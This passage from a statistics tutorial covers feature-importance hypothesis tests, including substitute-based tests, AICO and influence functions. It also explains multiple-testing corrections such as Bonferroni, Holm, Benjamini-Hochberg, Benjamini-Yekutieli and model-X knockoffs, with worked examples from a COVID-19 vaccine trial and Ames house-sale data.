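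With 300 cases and 100 features in correlated blocks, the type I error rate stayed at 5% for their method as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.8, while plain shuffling increasingly exceeded it. Both ranked the features about equally well. In data on 8,357 UK Biobank volunteers, plain shuffling flagged 66 brain measurements as important for predicting age, and their method dropped 16 of them. Nobody knows the right answer there, but fewer discoveries is what we'd expect if correlation had produced some of them. (Their printed algorithm divides the score by a standard deviation without the $\sqrt n$ that would make it a standard error, so anyone coding it should check this.)

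### Two chances to get a useless feature right

Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that such a score approaches zero for a useless feature if either the substitutes approach the right distribution or the fitted model stops depending on the feature. They call this property double robustness, which leave-one-out scores lack. In the earlier table, the model wrongly relies on $X_2$, but correct substitutes still give a score of zero. If the model had ignored $X_2$, even shuffling would have given zero.

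Double robustness protects the score better than the test. Suppose the fitted model had given $X_2$ a weight of 0.02 instead of 0.2, with the weight on $X_1$ still 0.8. The score and its standard error in each row of the table would both be a tenth as large, so the rejection rates would hardly change. Reyero Lobo's team make a related criticism of the normal test used by Chamma and colleagues, which doesn't account for the influence function vanishing at zero.

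They propose either widening the interval, as Verdinelli and Wasserman do, or running a Wilcoxon or sign test on the paired errors. The paired tests are valid at any sample size if the substitutes are drawn from the true distribution. If that distribution is estimated, the type I error rate is at most 5% plus the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability the two give to any event.

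That guarantee is weak in practice, because the distance is computed over the substitutes for all test cases jointly. If the estimated distribution is normal with the right spread but a mean that is off by a tenth of a standard deviation, the distance is 0.04 for one test case and 0.89 for 1,000. The actual error rate is usually much lower than the bound.

On a breast cancer data set, they added an artificial useless feature and varied its correlation with the real ones. The Wilcoxon test found important features while controlling the error rate for the artificial one, but the widened interval didn't find any important features.

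### Masking a feature with a fixed value

In *AICO*, Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2025) avoid modeling the features by replacing the tested feature's value with a fixed reference value, usually the training average. For each test case, they measure how much better the model performs with the real value than with the reference value. The null hypothesis is that the median improvement is zero or less.

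The test counts the cases where the real value does better than the substitute. If the median is exactly zero, the count follows the distribution of heads in fair coin flips. With 100 test cases, the probability of 59 or more improvements is 4.4%, and the probability of 58 or more is 6.7%. To make the error rate exactly 5%, the test rejects at 59 or more and, at exactly 58, rejects at random about a quarter of the time. An analyst can avoid the random decision by reporting the p-value as a range, which for 58 improvements is 0.044 to 0.067.

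Giesecke's team tested this on 19 simulated features, seven of them useless, with a million training cases and 500,000 test cases. They ran the experiment ten times, which gave 70 tests of useless features for each type of outcome. A valid test at the 5% level would wrongly find the feature significant in about 3.5 of those 70 on average.

| Method | False rejections, numerical outcome | False rejections, yes-or-no outcome |
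|---|---|---|
| AICO | 0 | 4 |
| Holdout randomization test | 4 | 13 |
| Leave-one-out | 2 | 33 |

AICO found all 12 important features every time and ran more than a thousand times faster than leave-one-out. The other methods probably made false rejections because the test set was so large that even tiny errors in a refitted model or an estimated distribution became statistically significant.

However, none of the seven useless features was correlated with an important one, so they don't cover the case where plain shuffling fails. In the earlier example with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, using the real value of the useless $X_2$ instead of its average improves the prediction in about 52.5% of cases. With 10,000 test cases, $X_2$ would almost certainly be significant under AICO. The test is exact for a question about the fitted model, but not for whether $X_2$ adds information in the population.

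Giesecke and colleagues prove that if a feature is conditionally independent of the outcome, masking it doesn't change the performance of the best possible predictor, but the converse is false. For example, suppose the best prediction is the product of two features that each average zero. If the analyst also holds the second feature at its average, the product is zero whether or not the first is masked, so the test fails to detect the first feature. Keeping the other features at their real values, as Giesecke and colleagues did in their experiments, solves this problem.

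Like the sign test for leave-one-out scores, AICO can also miss a feature that matters a lot for only a few people.

AICO therefore suits audits of a model that is already in use. In a model of credit card default trained on data from 30,000 cardholders in Taiwan, gender, marital status and age were significant under AICO. A lender would benefit from knowing this about its model, whether or not those features would help the best possible predictor.

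### When to use substitutes instead of influence functions

The main advantage of substitutes is power. In the earlier Gaussian example with 2,000 cases, sample splitting gives an average z of 0.88. If 1,000 cases are used for training and 1,000 for testing, the model is accurate and the substitutes are exact, a paired test with one substitute per case gives about 4.5, and the holdout randomization test gives the equivalent of about 6.3 because averaging over many draws removes the noise from any single draw.

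This advantage depends on modeling the feature well. Substitutes are the better choice when the features are lab measurements with roughly normal distributions, or when there are many unlabeled records. They are also attractive when each model takes days to train. If the feature is a diagnosis code or a free-text category that depends on the other features in complicated ways, predicting the outcome without it may be easier than generating realistic substitutes. In that case, the kernel test or a leave-one-out test against a positive threshold makes more sense.

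Neither approach can do much about near-duplicates, which the analyst still has to test as a group.

The calculations behind the p-value can also estimate how important the feature is. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that with squared error and one substitute per case, the average rise in error approaches twice the leave-one-out score, so the analyst should halve it. If the analyst averages the model's predictions over 100 substitutes before computing the error, the rise exceeds the score by only 1%. When the feature matters and the models are accurate enough, the influence function then gives a confidence interval for the score, so an analyst can use substitutes to test whether the importance is zero and the influence function to estimate its size.

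## Adjusting for many covariates with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Each p-value from the previous sections applies to one feature that the analyst chose in advance. But most analysts test a whole list of features and then look at the best results.

### How often useless features look important

Suppose 100 features are all useless, their tests are independent, and each score divided by its standard error gives a z-value with a standard normal distribution. The largest of the 100 z-values averages about 2.5. For a single feature chosen in advance, a z-value of 2.5 would have a one-sided p-value of 0.006, which is fairly strong evidence, but it is typical for the highest-scoring of 100 useless features.

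Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, gives the chance of at least one false rejection when all $m$ features are useless and the tests are independent:

$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^m$$

At $\alpha = 0.05$ this is 26% for 6 features, 85% for the 37 features in the intensive-care data, and 99.4% for 100 features.

Suppose, more realistically, that 50 of 1,000 features matter and each test has 80% power at the 5% level. On average, the analyst will reject the null for 40 features that matter and 47.5 that don't, so more than half of the findings will be false. Collecting more data would raise the number of true findings toward 50, but the number of false ones would stay at 47.5 on average.

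### Two error rates

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection in a set of tests, which statisticians call a family. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. If $R$ is the number of rejections and $V$ is the number of false ones, then

$$\text{family-wise error rate} = P(V > 0), \qquad \text{FDR} = E\left[\frac{V}{\max(R, 1)}\right]$$

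The maximum in the denominator makes the share zero when the analyst rejects nothing. In the example with 1,000 features, the family-wise error rate is essentially 100% and the FDR is about 54%.

Burk and colleagues recommend controlling the family-wise error rate in confirmatory work, where avoiding false positives takes priority, and say that controlling the FDR is often enough in exploratory work. For example, a laboratory that will retest every gene on its list can tolerate one useless gene in twenty, but a false finding is a serious error for a regulator deciding whether a drug's label should recommend a different dose for women.

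The family-wise guarantee also holds for any subset of the list. If there is a 95% chance that a list of 40 features contains no false findings, there is at least a 95% chance that the three a reader cares about are all real. An FDR of 5% does not ensure this, because the false findings could be concentrated among those three.

The FDR is also an average over repeated studies, so the share of false findings on any one list can be higher. If the FDR is at most 5%, the chance that at least half of the findings are false is at most 10%, since otherwise the average share would exceed 5% (this bound is in Hemerik's exercises). When no feature matters, every rejection is false, so the FDR equals the family-wise error rate.

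### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction rejects the null only for features with a p-value of at most $\alpha/m$. Each useless feature then has at most an $\alpha/m$ chance of passing, and there are at most $m$ of them, so the chance that any of them passes is at most $\alpha$. This bound holds for any dependence between the tests.

Holm's procedure improves on Bonferroni at no cost:

1. Compare the smallest p-value with $\alpha/m$.
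2. If it passes, compare the second smallest with $\alpha/(m-1)$, the third with $\alpha/(m-2)$, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value that fails, and reject the null for all the features before it.

To see why this is valid, let $m_0$ be the number of useless features. The chance that any of them has a p-value of at most $\alpha/m_0$ is at most $\alpha$. Suppose none does. When the procedure reaches its first useless feature, it has rejected only real ones, so at least $m_0$ features remain and the cutoff is at most $\alpha/m_0$. The useless feature's p-value is above this cutoff, so the procedure stops without rejecting it.

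Holm rejects everything that Bonferroni rejects and sometimes more, so there is no reason to prefer Bonferroni for testing. Bonferroni is still useful for confidence intervals. As Hemerik notes, an analyst with $m$ scores can build each interval at confidence level $1 - \alpha/m$, and the probability that all the intervals contain their true values is then at least $1 - \alpha$. With six normally distributed scores, this makes each interval about 35% wider than an unadjusted one. Most other corrections have no matching set of intervals.

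### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced the FDR in 1995, together with a procedure for controlling it. The idea is to estimate the share of false findings at each possible cutoff. Suppose an analyst tests 1,000 features and 20 have a p-value of at most 0.001. If every feature were useless, about one would pass this cutoff by chance. So at most about one of the 20 findings is false, a share of 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure uses the most lenient cutoff at which this estimate is no more than $\alpha$:

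1. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$.
2. Compare each $p_{(i)}$ with its own cutoff, $i\alpha/m$.
3. Find the largest $i$ for which $p_{(i)} \le i\alpha/m$.
4. Reject the null for that feature and for every feature with a smaller p-value.

Some features in step 4 may have missed their own cutoffs. Hemerik has an exercise with five p-values where this happens:

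| Rank | p-value | Cutoff at $\alpha = 0.05$ | p-value × 5 / rank | BH-adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.01 | 0.075 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.02 | 0.0625 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.720 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The third p-value just meets its cutoff, so BH rejects the first three nulls, even though the first two p-values are above their own cutoffs. This makes sense because rejecting every null with a p-value of at most 0.03 would select at most 5 × 0.03 = 0.15 useless features on average, which is 5% of the three selected. Bonferroni and Holm reject nothing here, because the smallest p-value is above 0.01.

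The last column holds adjusted p-values. A feature's adjusted p-value is the smallest $\alpha$ at which the procedure would reject its null, so a reader can compare it directly with 0.05. For BH it is

$$p^{\text{adj}}_{(i)} = \min_{j \ge i}\ \frac{m}{j}\,p_{(j)}$$

For Benjamini-Hochberg, the analyst multiplies each p-value in the table by $m$ divided by its rank, then takes the smallest result in that row or any row below. For Holm, the analyst multiplies $p_{(i)}$ by $m - i + 1$ and takes the largest result in that row or any row above. For Bonferroni, the analyst multiplies every p-value by $m$. Results above 1 become 1.

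Hemerik warns that an adjusted p-value has no meaning by itself, because it may depend on the other p-values in the family. The analyst also has to choose $\alpha$ without looking at the data. Switching from 5% to 10% after seeing an adjusted p-value of 0.07 makes the guarantee meaningless.

The procedures differ a lot on the 1,000 features from earlier. Real features with 80% power at the 5% level have an average z of about 2.49. If the tests are independent, the expected results are roughly:

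| Rule | p-value cutoff | False findings | True findings (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, 5% | 0.05 | 47.5 | 40 |
| Bonferroni or Holm, 5% | 0.00005 | 0.05 | 4 |
| BH, 5% | 0.0006 | 0.6 | 11 |
| BH, 10% | 0.0019 | 1.8 | 17 |

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure finds nearly three times as many real features as Bonferroni, but it still misses most of them. A feature that has an 80% chance of detection when tested alone is hard to detect when it is one of 1,000 tested.

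The findings on a BH list aren't equally reliable. In this example, about 5% of the features on the list at the 5% level are useless, but a feature whose p-value is right at the cutoff has about a 12% chance of being useless. Without a correction, a feature with a p-value of exactly 0.05 would have about an 87% chance of being useless.

Hemerik also compares the procedures on real data from 2,930 home sales in Ames, Iowa, with covariates such as lot area and roof style. Of 279 null hypotheses, Holm rejected 36 and BH rejected 58. Roughly, BH gives 22 more findings, but about three of its 58 would be false.

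### Why the procedure controls the FDR

The proof is short if the useless features' p-values are independent of each other and of the real features' p-values, and are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) gives three versions. The easiest to follow changes one p-value at a time.

The share of rejections that are false is a sum over the useless features. Each one contributes $1/R$ if the procedure rejects its null, where $R$ is the total number of rejections, and 0 otherwise. Suppose we replace the p-value $P_k$ of one useless feature $k$ with 0 and leave the others alone. Let $R_k$ be the number of rejections the procedure then makes. The procedure always rejects a null whose p-value is 0, so $R_k$ is at least 1.

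Suppose $R_k = r$. If feature $k$'s actual p-value is at most $r\alpha/m$, restoring it doesn't change how many p-values are at or below this threshold, so the procedure still rejects $r$ features, including feature $k$. If it is above $r\alpha/m$, the procedure doesn't reject feature $k$.

$R_k$ depends only on the other features' p-values, so it carries no information about $P_k$. Given $R_k = r$, the procedure therefore rejects feature $k$ with probability $r\alpha/m$, and the feature contributes $1/r$ when that happens. Its expected contribution is

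$$\frac{r\alpha}{m} \times \frac{1}{r} = \frac{\alpha}{m}$$

The $r$ cancels, so the answer is the same whatever the other features do. Adding up the $m_0$ useless features gives

$$\text{FDR} = \frac{m_0}{m}\,\alpha$$

With 950 useless features out of 1,000 and $\alpha = 0.05$, the FDR is 4.75%. If only 500 were useless, the FDR would be 2.5%, so BH is more conservative than necessary when many features matter.

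The proof uses only one fact about $P_k$, that it falls below $r\alpha/m$ with probability $r\alpha/m$. If the test is conservative, that probability is smaller and the FDR is lower still. If the test rejects too often, the guarantee fails, and it can fail by more than the error rate at the 5% level suggests. In the earlier paired leave-one-out example with biased models, a useless feature's z centered on 0.75 and the test rejected about 19% of the time instead of 5%, nearly four times too often. At a cutoff of 0.0006, the same test rejects about 0.6% of the time, more than ten times too often. Among 950 useless features, about six would pass that cutoff instead of 0.6.

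The proof also needs independence, which rarely holds exactly for features tested on the same data. The next section covers dependent tests.

### Six covariates in a vaccine trial

The COVID-19 vaccine trial that Morzywołek and colleagues studied shows how much the correction can matter even with a short list. The stage they studied enrolled 13,002 people. They analyzed the 597 who had evidence of an earlier infection and followed the protocol, of whom 305 got the vaccine and 292 the placebo. The outcome was the level of antibodies able to neutralize an Omicron strain on day 43, about three weeks after the second dose.

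Each of six covariates was tested for whether it helps predict how much a person benefits from the vaccine. Two of the covariates are pre-vaccination levels of neutralizing antibodies, which block infection of cells, and of binding antibodies, which attach to the virus's spike protein. Each covariate's importance score is a kernel norm, and its p-value comes from the bootstrap test described in the section on kernel methods.

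| Covariate | Leave-one-out score | p-value | Keep-one-in score | p-value | Shapley score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.0468 | 0.5172 | 0.0593 | 0.2532 | 0.0503 | 0.3182 |
| Country | 0.0268 | 0.0920 | 0.0477 | 0.0000 | 0.0338 | 0.0028 |
| Neutralizing antibodies | 0.0046 | 0.2568 | 0.0290 | 0.0028 | 0.0104 | 0.0166 |
| Body mass index | 0.0252 | 0.2538 | 0.0092 | 0.9214 | 0.0127 | 0.8046 |
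| Binding antibodies | 0.0051 | 0.4212 | 0.0111 | 0.1682 | 0.0049 | 0.1996 |
| Sex | 0.0045 | 0.6736 | 0.0071 | 0.1436 | 0.0037 | 0.1802 |

Age has the largest score on every measure, but a useless covariate with equally noisy scores would score at least as high a quarter to half of the time. Body mass index also has a larger Shapley score than neutralizing antibodies, although its p-value is 0.80 and theirs is 0.017.

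Before any correction, country and neutralizing antibodies are significant at the 5% level by keep-one-in and Shapley, but no covariate is significant by leave-one-out. Both results make biological sense. People with low antibody levels at the start gained more from the vaccine, which Morzywołek and colleagues attribute partly to a limit on how many antibodies the body will make against one virus. The benefit was highest in Ghana and the United States and lowest in Japan, Kenya and Mexico, where the placebo group had notably higher antibody levels, possibly because more people there had already caught an Omicron strain.

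If so, country and antibody levels both partly reflect a person's past exposure to the virus. That would help explain the leave-one-out results. The score for neutralizing antibodies drops from 0.0290 alone to 0.0046 when the other five covariates are available, and one of those five is another measure of antibodies against the same virus.

The correction is easy to do by hand for the six Shapley p-values:

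| Covariate | p-value | Rank | p-value × 6 / rank | BH-adjusted | Holm-adjusted | Bonferroni-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.0028 | 1 | 0.0168 | 0.0168 | 0.0168 | 0.0168 |
| Neutralizing antibodies | 0.0166 | 2 | 0.0498 | 0.0498 | 0.0830 | 0.0996 |
| Sex | 0.1802 | 3 | 0.3604 | 0.2994 | 0.7208 | 1 |
| Binding antibodies | 0.1996 | 4 | 0.2994 | 0.2994 | 0.7208 | 1 |
| Age | 0.3182 | 5 | 0.3818 | 0.3818 | 0.7208 | 1 |
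| Body mass index | 0.8046 | 6 | 0.8046 | 0.8046 | 0.8046 | 1 |

Sex gets 0.2994 instead of 0.3604 because the row below it has a smaller value. The BH column matches the adjusted p-values that Morzywołek and colleagues report.

Country is significant under all three corrections. Neutralizing antibodies are significant under BH (adjusted p = 0.0498), but not under Holm (0.0166 × 5 = 0.083) or Bonferroni (0.0996).

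On the keep-one-in measure, both covariates are clearly significant. Neutralizing antibodies have an adjusted p-value of 0.0084 under BH and 0.014 under Holm. This is also relevant to the borderline Shapley result, because a feature's Shapley value is an average of gains that includes the gain from using the feature alone. Gains from other subsets could in theory cancel that gain, but Morzywołek and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. The two tests together therefore give stronger evidence that neutralizing antibodies matter than the Shapley test alone.

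The smallest BH-adjusted p-value in a family is the p-value of Simes' test, which tests whether any feature in the family matters. For leave-one-out it is 0.51, so there is no evidence here that any single covariate adds information beyond the other five. The six could still be jointly useful, because leave-one-out tests can all fail to reject when covariates overlap.

### A p-value of zero

The table gives country a keep-one-in p-value of 0.0000, but a valid p-value can't be zero, because that would mean the result was impossible under the null. This p-value is the fraction of bootstrap draws that are at least as large as the observed value. Every p-value in the table is a multiple of 0.0002, which fits the 5,000 draws that Morzywołek and colleagues used in their simulations. With 5,000 draws, 0.0000 means that none reached the observed value, so it should be read as below about 1/5,000,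 or 0.0002.

Hemerik recommends counting the original statistic as one of the simulated ones, so that the smallest possible p-value is 1/5,001. This change is trivial for country, whose keep-one-in p-value becomes 0.0002, or 0.0012 after BH adjustment.

Counting the original statistic as one of the draws reverses the Shapley result for neutralizing antibodies. The p-value of 0.0166 is 83 draws out of 5,000. Doing so makes it 84 out of 5,001, or 0.0168, and raises the BH-adjusted p-value from 0.0498 to 0.0504. Rerunning the bootstrap with a different random seed could also reverse the result, because a p-value near 0.0166 from 5,000 draws has a standard error of about 0.0018 and could easily have been 0.015 or 0.018. More draws would reduce this noise, but it's better to treat an adjusted p-value this close to 0.05 as borderline than to base the conclusion on one bootstrap draw.

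### Why the scores and standard errors don't give these p-values

Morzywołek and colleagues also print a column of standard errors. For the Shapley score of neutralizing antibodies, the standard error is 0.0086, so the score divided by its standard error is 0.0104/0.0086 = 1.21. An ordinary one-sided z-test would then give a p-value of 0.11 instead of 0.0166. For body mass index, the ratio is 0.43 and the z-test gives 0.33, while the printed p-value is 0.80. The z-test's p-value is too large for the first covariate and too small for the second.

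One reason is that a kernel norm can't be negative. Random error in any direction increases it, so a useless covariate's norm is typically well above zero. The z-test assumes that a useless covariate's score scatters around zero, so any positive score counts as at least slight evidence of importance. In the bootstrap test, which allows for this, body mass index scored lower than most useless covariates would.

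The other reason seems to be that the values in the standard error column behave like half-widths of 95% intervals. In all 18 rows, the score is larger than the printed standard error exactly when the p-value is below 0.05, as it would be if the column held the 95% bootstrap cutoff for the norm.

Sex provides another check. It takes two values in these data, so its keep-one-in function only estimates the difference in benefit between men and women, and the test should agree with an ordinary two-sided z-test. The score is 0.0071 and the printed standard error is 0.0093. If 0.0093 is actually 1.96 standard errors, z is 1.50 and the two-sided p-value is 0.13, close to the printed 0.14. If 0.0093 is one standard error, the two-sided p-value is 0.45.

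On this reading, the 95% interval for the Shapley score is zero to about 0.12 for age and about 0.01 to 0.06 for country, so we can't rule out that age matters more than country.

### Which tests belong in the family

Morzywołek and colleagues corrected each measure separately, so each family has six tests. Other choices would have given the Shapley test for neutralizing antibodies a different adjusted p-value:

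| Family | Number of tests | Rank of this p-value | BH-adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| This test alone | 1 | 1 | 0.0166 |
| Shapley | 6 | 2 | 0.0498 |
| Shapley and keep-one-in | 12 | 4 | 0.0498 |
| All three measures | 18 | 4 | 0.0747 |
| Shapley and leave-one-out | 12 | 2 | 0.0996 |

The adjusted p-value for neutralizing antibodies depends on both the number of tests in the family and how their p-values rank. Adding the six keep-one-in tests does not increase it, because two of them have very small p-values that rank ahead of neutralizing antibodies and offset the larger family. Adding the six leave-one-out tests doubles it, because none of them ranks ahead.

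Statistical theory can't determine which row is right, because that depends on how the results will be used. A reasonable rule is to include every test that could have produced a finding. If the trial's researchers would call a covariate important whenever it passes on *any* measure, all 18 tests belong together. Three families are defensible if each measure answers a separate question for a separate decision, but the 5% guarantee then applies to each family, not to the combined list. If no covariate mattered and the three families were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be about 14%.

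The simplest solution is to choose one measure as the main analysis and treat the others as descriptive. In the trial, choosing keep-one-in would have given two clear findings and no borderline ones, while choosing leave-one-out would have given none. Because the findings depend on the measure, the choice has to be made before anyone sees the scores, preferably in a written analysis plan that the people who will act on the results have agreed to.

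Changing the family of tests after seeing the p-values is another way of selecting results. If the researchers had dropped age and body mass index because their p-values were high, the adjusted Shapley p-value for neutralizing antibodies would have fallen to 0.033. If they had added a seventh covariate with a high p-value, and the other p-values had stayed the same, the adjusted p-value would have risen to 0.058. Tests that an analyst ran but left out of the report still belong in the family.

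An analyst can safely shorten the list with a filter that doesn't use the outcome. Hemerik, for example, removed nearly constant variables from the house-price data before testing. Combining near-duplicates into one group also shortens the list, and leave-one-out tests need this grouping anyway. In the vaccine trial, the two antibody measurements could have been tested together as one group.

Which tests are included in the family can change the results, even when nobody is trying to get a particular answer. In the house-price data, BH rejected 17 nulls when Hemerik applied it only to the 31 numerical covariates. The p-value cutoff was about 17 × 0.05/31 = 0.027, compared with 58 × 0.05/279 = 0.010 for all 279 tests. A numerical covariate with a p-value of 0.02 would be significant in the smaller family but not in the larger one.

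Features already known to be important can make BH more lenient toward the others. Suppose an analyst tests ten new features, and one has a p-value of 0.04 while the other nine are all above 0.4. The first feature's BH-adjusted p-value is 0.4. If the analyst adds 90 established predictors whose p-values are nearly zero, that feature ranks 91st out of 100, and its adjusted p-value falls to 0.04 × 100/91 = 0.044. BH still controls the FDR of the whole list, because nearly everything on it is real, but the evidence for the new feature hasn't changed. Under Holm, its adjusted p-value is 0.4 in both cases. An analyst who includes known predictors in a screen should therefore correct the new features separately.

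## Dependent tests and very long lists of features

The last section's proof that BH controls the FDR doesn't cover most importance tests, because tests on the same data are rarely independent.

### Why importance p-values depend on each other

Correlation between features is one reason their tests are dependent. Two features with a correlation of 0.9 carry nearly the same information, so their keep-one-in tests tend to succeed or fail together. If the tests measure what each feature adds to the other, one may be more likely to succeed when the other fails. In a linear regression on these two features, the errors in the estimated coefficients have a correlation of −0.9, so a sample that gives too high an estimate for one usually gives too low an estimate for the other.

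The tests can also be dependent because they share a model. An analyst who computes 37 leave-one-out scores compares 37 reduced models with the same full model. If the full model happens to perform well, for example because of a lucky random seed, all 37 scores are too high.

The tests also share their evaluation cases, which matters most for sample splitting, where the full and reduced models are evaluated on separate halves of the cases. Removing a useless feature barely changes the model's predictions, so the feature's score mostly reflects which half was easier to predict. If the analyst uses the same halves for every feature, all the useless features get nearly the same p-value.

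Suppose 950 of 1,000 features are useless and their p-values are identical. BH at the 5% level selects none of the useless features in 95% of studies and all 950 in the other 5%. The FDR is 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75%, the same as with independent tests, but one study in twenty produces a list that is 95% false. The analyst can make the p-values much less dependent by randomly choosing, separately for each feature, which cases to use for scoring each model.

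### When BH still controls the FDR

BH remains valid under a condition called positive regression dependence, as Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) proved in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*. Roughly, a high test statistic for a useless feature must never make high statistics for other features less likely. Formally, let $X$ be the list of all the test statistics. For each useless feature $i$, the probability

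$$P(X \in D \mid X_i = x)$$

must not fall as $x$ rises, for any set $D$ that $X$ cannot leave when some of its values increase. For one-sided tests with normally distributed statistics, it is enough that no useless feature's statistic is negatively correlated with any other statistic. The FDR is then at most $m_0\alpha/m$, as under independence.

The identical p-values above meet this condition, but the regression coefficients with correlation −0.9 do not. *Panning for Gold* notes that even exact p-values from an ordinary linear regression are generally neither independent nor positively regression dependent.

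For about twenty years, statisticians widely believed that BH controls the FDR for two-sided normal tests with any correlations, even without the condition. Dobriban (2026) disproved this in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, with a proof found by the AI model GPT-5.6 Pro. In the counterexample, 96% of the features are useless, and one shared random factor pushes their statistics away from zero while it pulls those of the useful features toward zero. At a level of 1%, the FDR is above 1.04% when the number of tests is large enough.

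*How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (Lihua Lei, 2026) shows that the excess FDR can be larger. At a nominal 5%, the worst-case FDR is at least 6.3% for two-sided tests and 8.1% for one-sided tests. At a nominal 1%, it is at least 1.36% for two-sided tests and 1.83% for one-sided tests. The ratio of the worst-case FDR to the nominal level grows without limit as the nominal level shrinks. The one-sided case matters more here because most importance tests are one-sided. Inflation in that case requires negative correlations between the statistics of useless and useful features. Leave-one-out tests can produce such correlations when the features are positively correlated, though probably not in the worst-case pattern.

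Benjamini and Yekutieli showed that under any dependence, the FDR of BH is at most $m_0\alpha/m$ times $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, a factor of about 9.8 for 10,000 tests. In *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*, Shang and Guo (2026) found a bound that doesn't grow with the number of tests, provided the correlations shrink with distance along the list, as they might for genetic variants along a chromosome. Their factor is about 15 at the 5% level if every feature is useless, so their bound is tighter only for lists far longer than 10,000 tests.

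### One list can be much worse than the average

These results are about the FDR, an average over repeated studies. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, explains why that average is usually stable while individual lists vary widely.

Suppose an analyst uses BH at 10% to test 1,000 features, 950 of which are useless. BH rejects the null hypothesis for 20 features, so its p-value cutoff is 20 × 0.10/1,000 = 0.002. On average, 950 × 0.002 = 1.9 useless features fall below a fixed cutoff of 0.002, or 9.5% of a list of 20. But correlated noise makes the useless features' p-values cluster. If six of them fall below the cutoff in this data set, 30% of the list is false, and the analyst cannot tell this from the number of rejections.

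When the noise produces many false findings, it usually also raises the total number of findings, so the average share of false findings stays nearly constant. For weakly correlated two-sided tests with many real effects, Sun calculates that a typical correlation of 0.1 moves this average by about 1% of its nominal value. The standard deviation of the share is about 60% of that value.

Sun also ran BH at 10% on 1,000 data sets that combined real noise from liver gene expression with artificial effects in a tenth of the genes. The average share of false findings was 8.0%, below the nominal 9%. In the worst fifth of the data sets, the average was 27%.

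An analyst can try to estimate the share of false discoveries in a particular list. Sun uses cashr, a method that infers how spread out the noise is from all the test statistics in the data set. In a leukemia study of 7,128 genes, BH at 10% made 1,579 discoveries, and cashr estimated that 54% of them were false. Cashr tended to overestimate this share in the simulations, but an estimate that high is still a good reason to distrust the list.

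### The price of a guarantee

The Benjamini-Yekutieli (BY) correction controls the FDR under any dependence between the tests. It runs BH with $\alpha$ divided by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, or equivalently multiplies each BH-adjusted p-value by that sum. The sum is 2.45 for 6 tests, 4.2 for 37 and about 7.5 for 1,000.

In the vaccine trial, switching from BH to BY raises the adjusted Shapley p-value for country from 0.0168 to 0.041 and the one for neutralizing antibodies from 0.0498 to 0.122. Holm's procedure gives smaller values than BY, 0.0168 and 0.083. Like BY, Holm is valid under any dependence between the tests, and it controls the stricter family-wise error rate, so BY is the worse choice here.

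BY improves on Bonferroni only when there are many findings. Its cutoff for the $i$-th smallest p-value is more lenient than Bonferroni's only if $i$ is larger than the sum, so the advantage starts at the third smallest p-value for 6 tests and the eighth smallest for 1,000. In the last section's example with 50 useful features among 1,000, BH at 5% found about 11 of them and Bonferroni about 4, while BY would find about 2.

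Burk and colleagues list BY as the option that works under arbitrary dependence. Holm is a reasonable choice for short lists and BH for long exploratory ones, with BY reserved for long lists where the analyst expects many findings and must guarantee FDR control.

### How many random draws a long list needs

Randomization tests have a separate problem with long lists. With $B$ random substitutes per feature, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$. If only one of 1,000 features matters, BH at 5% can find it only if its p-value is at most 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005, so the test needs 19,999 draws. If $k$ features all reach the smallest possible p-value, the requirement is

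$$B + 1 \ge \frac{m}{k\alpha}$$

and BY multiplies the right-hand side by about 7.5.

| Features at the smallest p-value, out of 1,000 | Draws per feature, BH at 5% | Draws per feature, BY at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,999 | about 150,000 |
| 10 | 1,999 | about 15,000 |
| 50 | 399 | about 3,000 |

If a model takes one second to fit, a test that refits it for each of 20,000 draws per feature would take about 230 days for 1,000 features. The holdout version avoids the refitting.

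The analyst can also stop testing unpromising features early. One valid rule is to stop once ten substitutes have scored at least as well as the real column, and to use ten divided by the number of draws so far as the p-value. A useless feature then needs fewer than 100 draws on average, even with a limit of 20,000.

### Knockoffs

Model-X knockoffs avoid both problems because they control the FDR without p-values. *Panning for Gold* introduced the method, which has five steps:

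1. Generate a synthetic copy of every feature without looking at the outcome. The copies must be knockoffs, the interchangeable substitutes that Watson and Wright's test also uses.
2. Fit one model to all the features and all the copies together.
3. Compute a signed statistic for each feature, $W_j$, such as the absolute size of the feature's coefficient minus that of its copy.
4. Find the smallest cutoff $t$ for which

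$$\frac{1 + \text{number of features with } W_j \le -t}{\text{number of features with } W_j \ge t} \le q$$

where $q$ is the target FDR.

5. Select every feature with $W_j \ge t$.

A feature that matters tends to beat its copy, so its $W_j$ is large and positive. A useless feature is interchangeable with its copy, so the sign of its $W_j$ is a fair coin flip. The number of features below $-t$ therefore estimates how many useless features are above $t$. Here is an invented example with $q = 10\%$:

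| Cutoff $t$ | Features at or above $t$ | Features at or below $-t$ | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 9 | 10/60 = 17% |
| 0.2 | 40 | 3 | 4/40 = 10% |
| 0.3 | 15 | 1 | 2/15 = 13% |

If these are the only possible cutoffs, the method uses 0.2 and selects 40 features. The guarantee holds for any sample size and any dependence between the features, because the useless features' signs are still independent and equally likely to be positive or negative.

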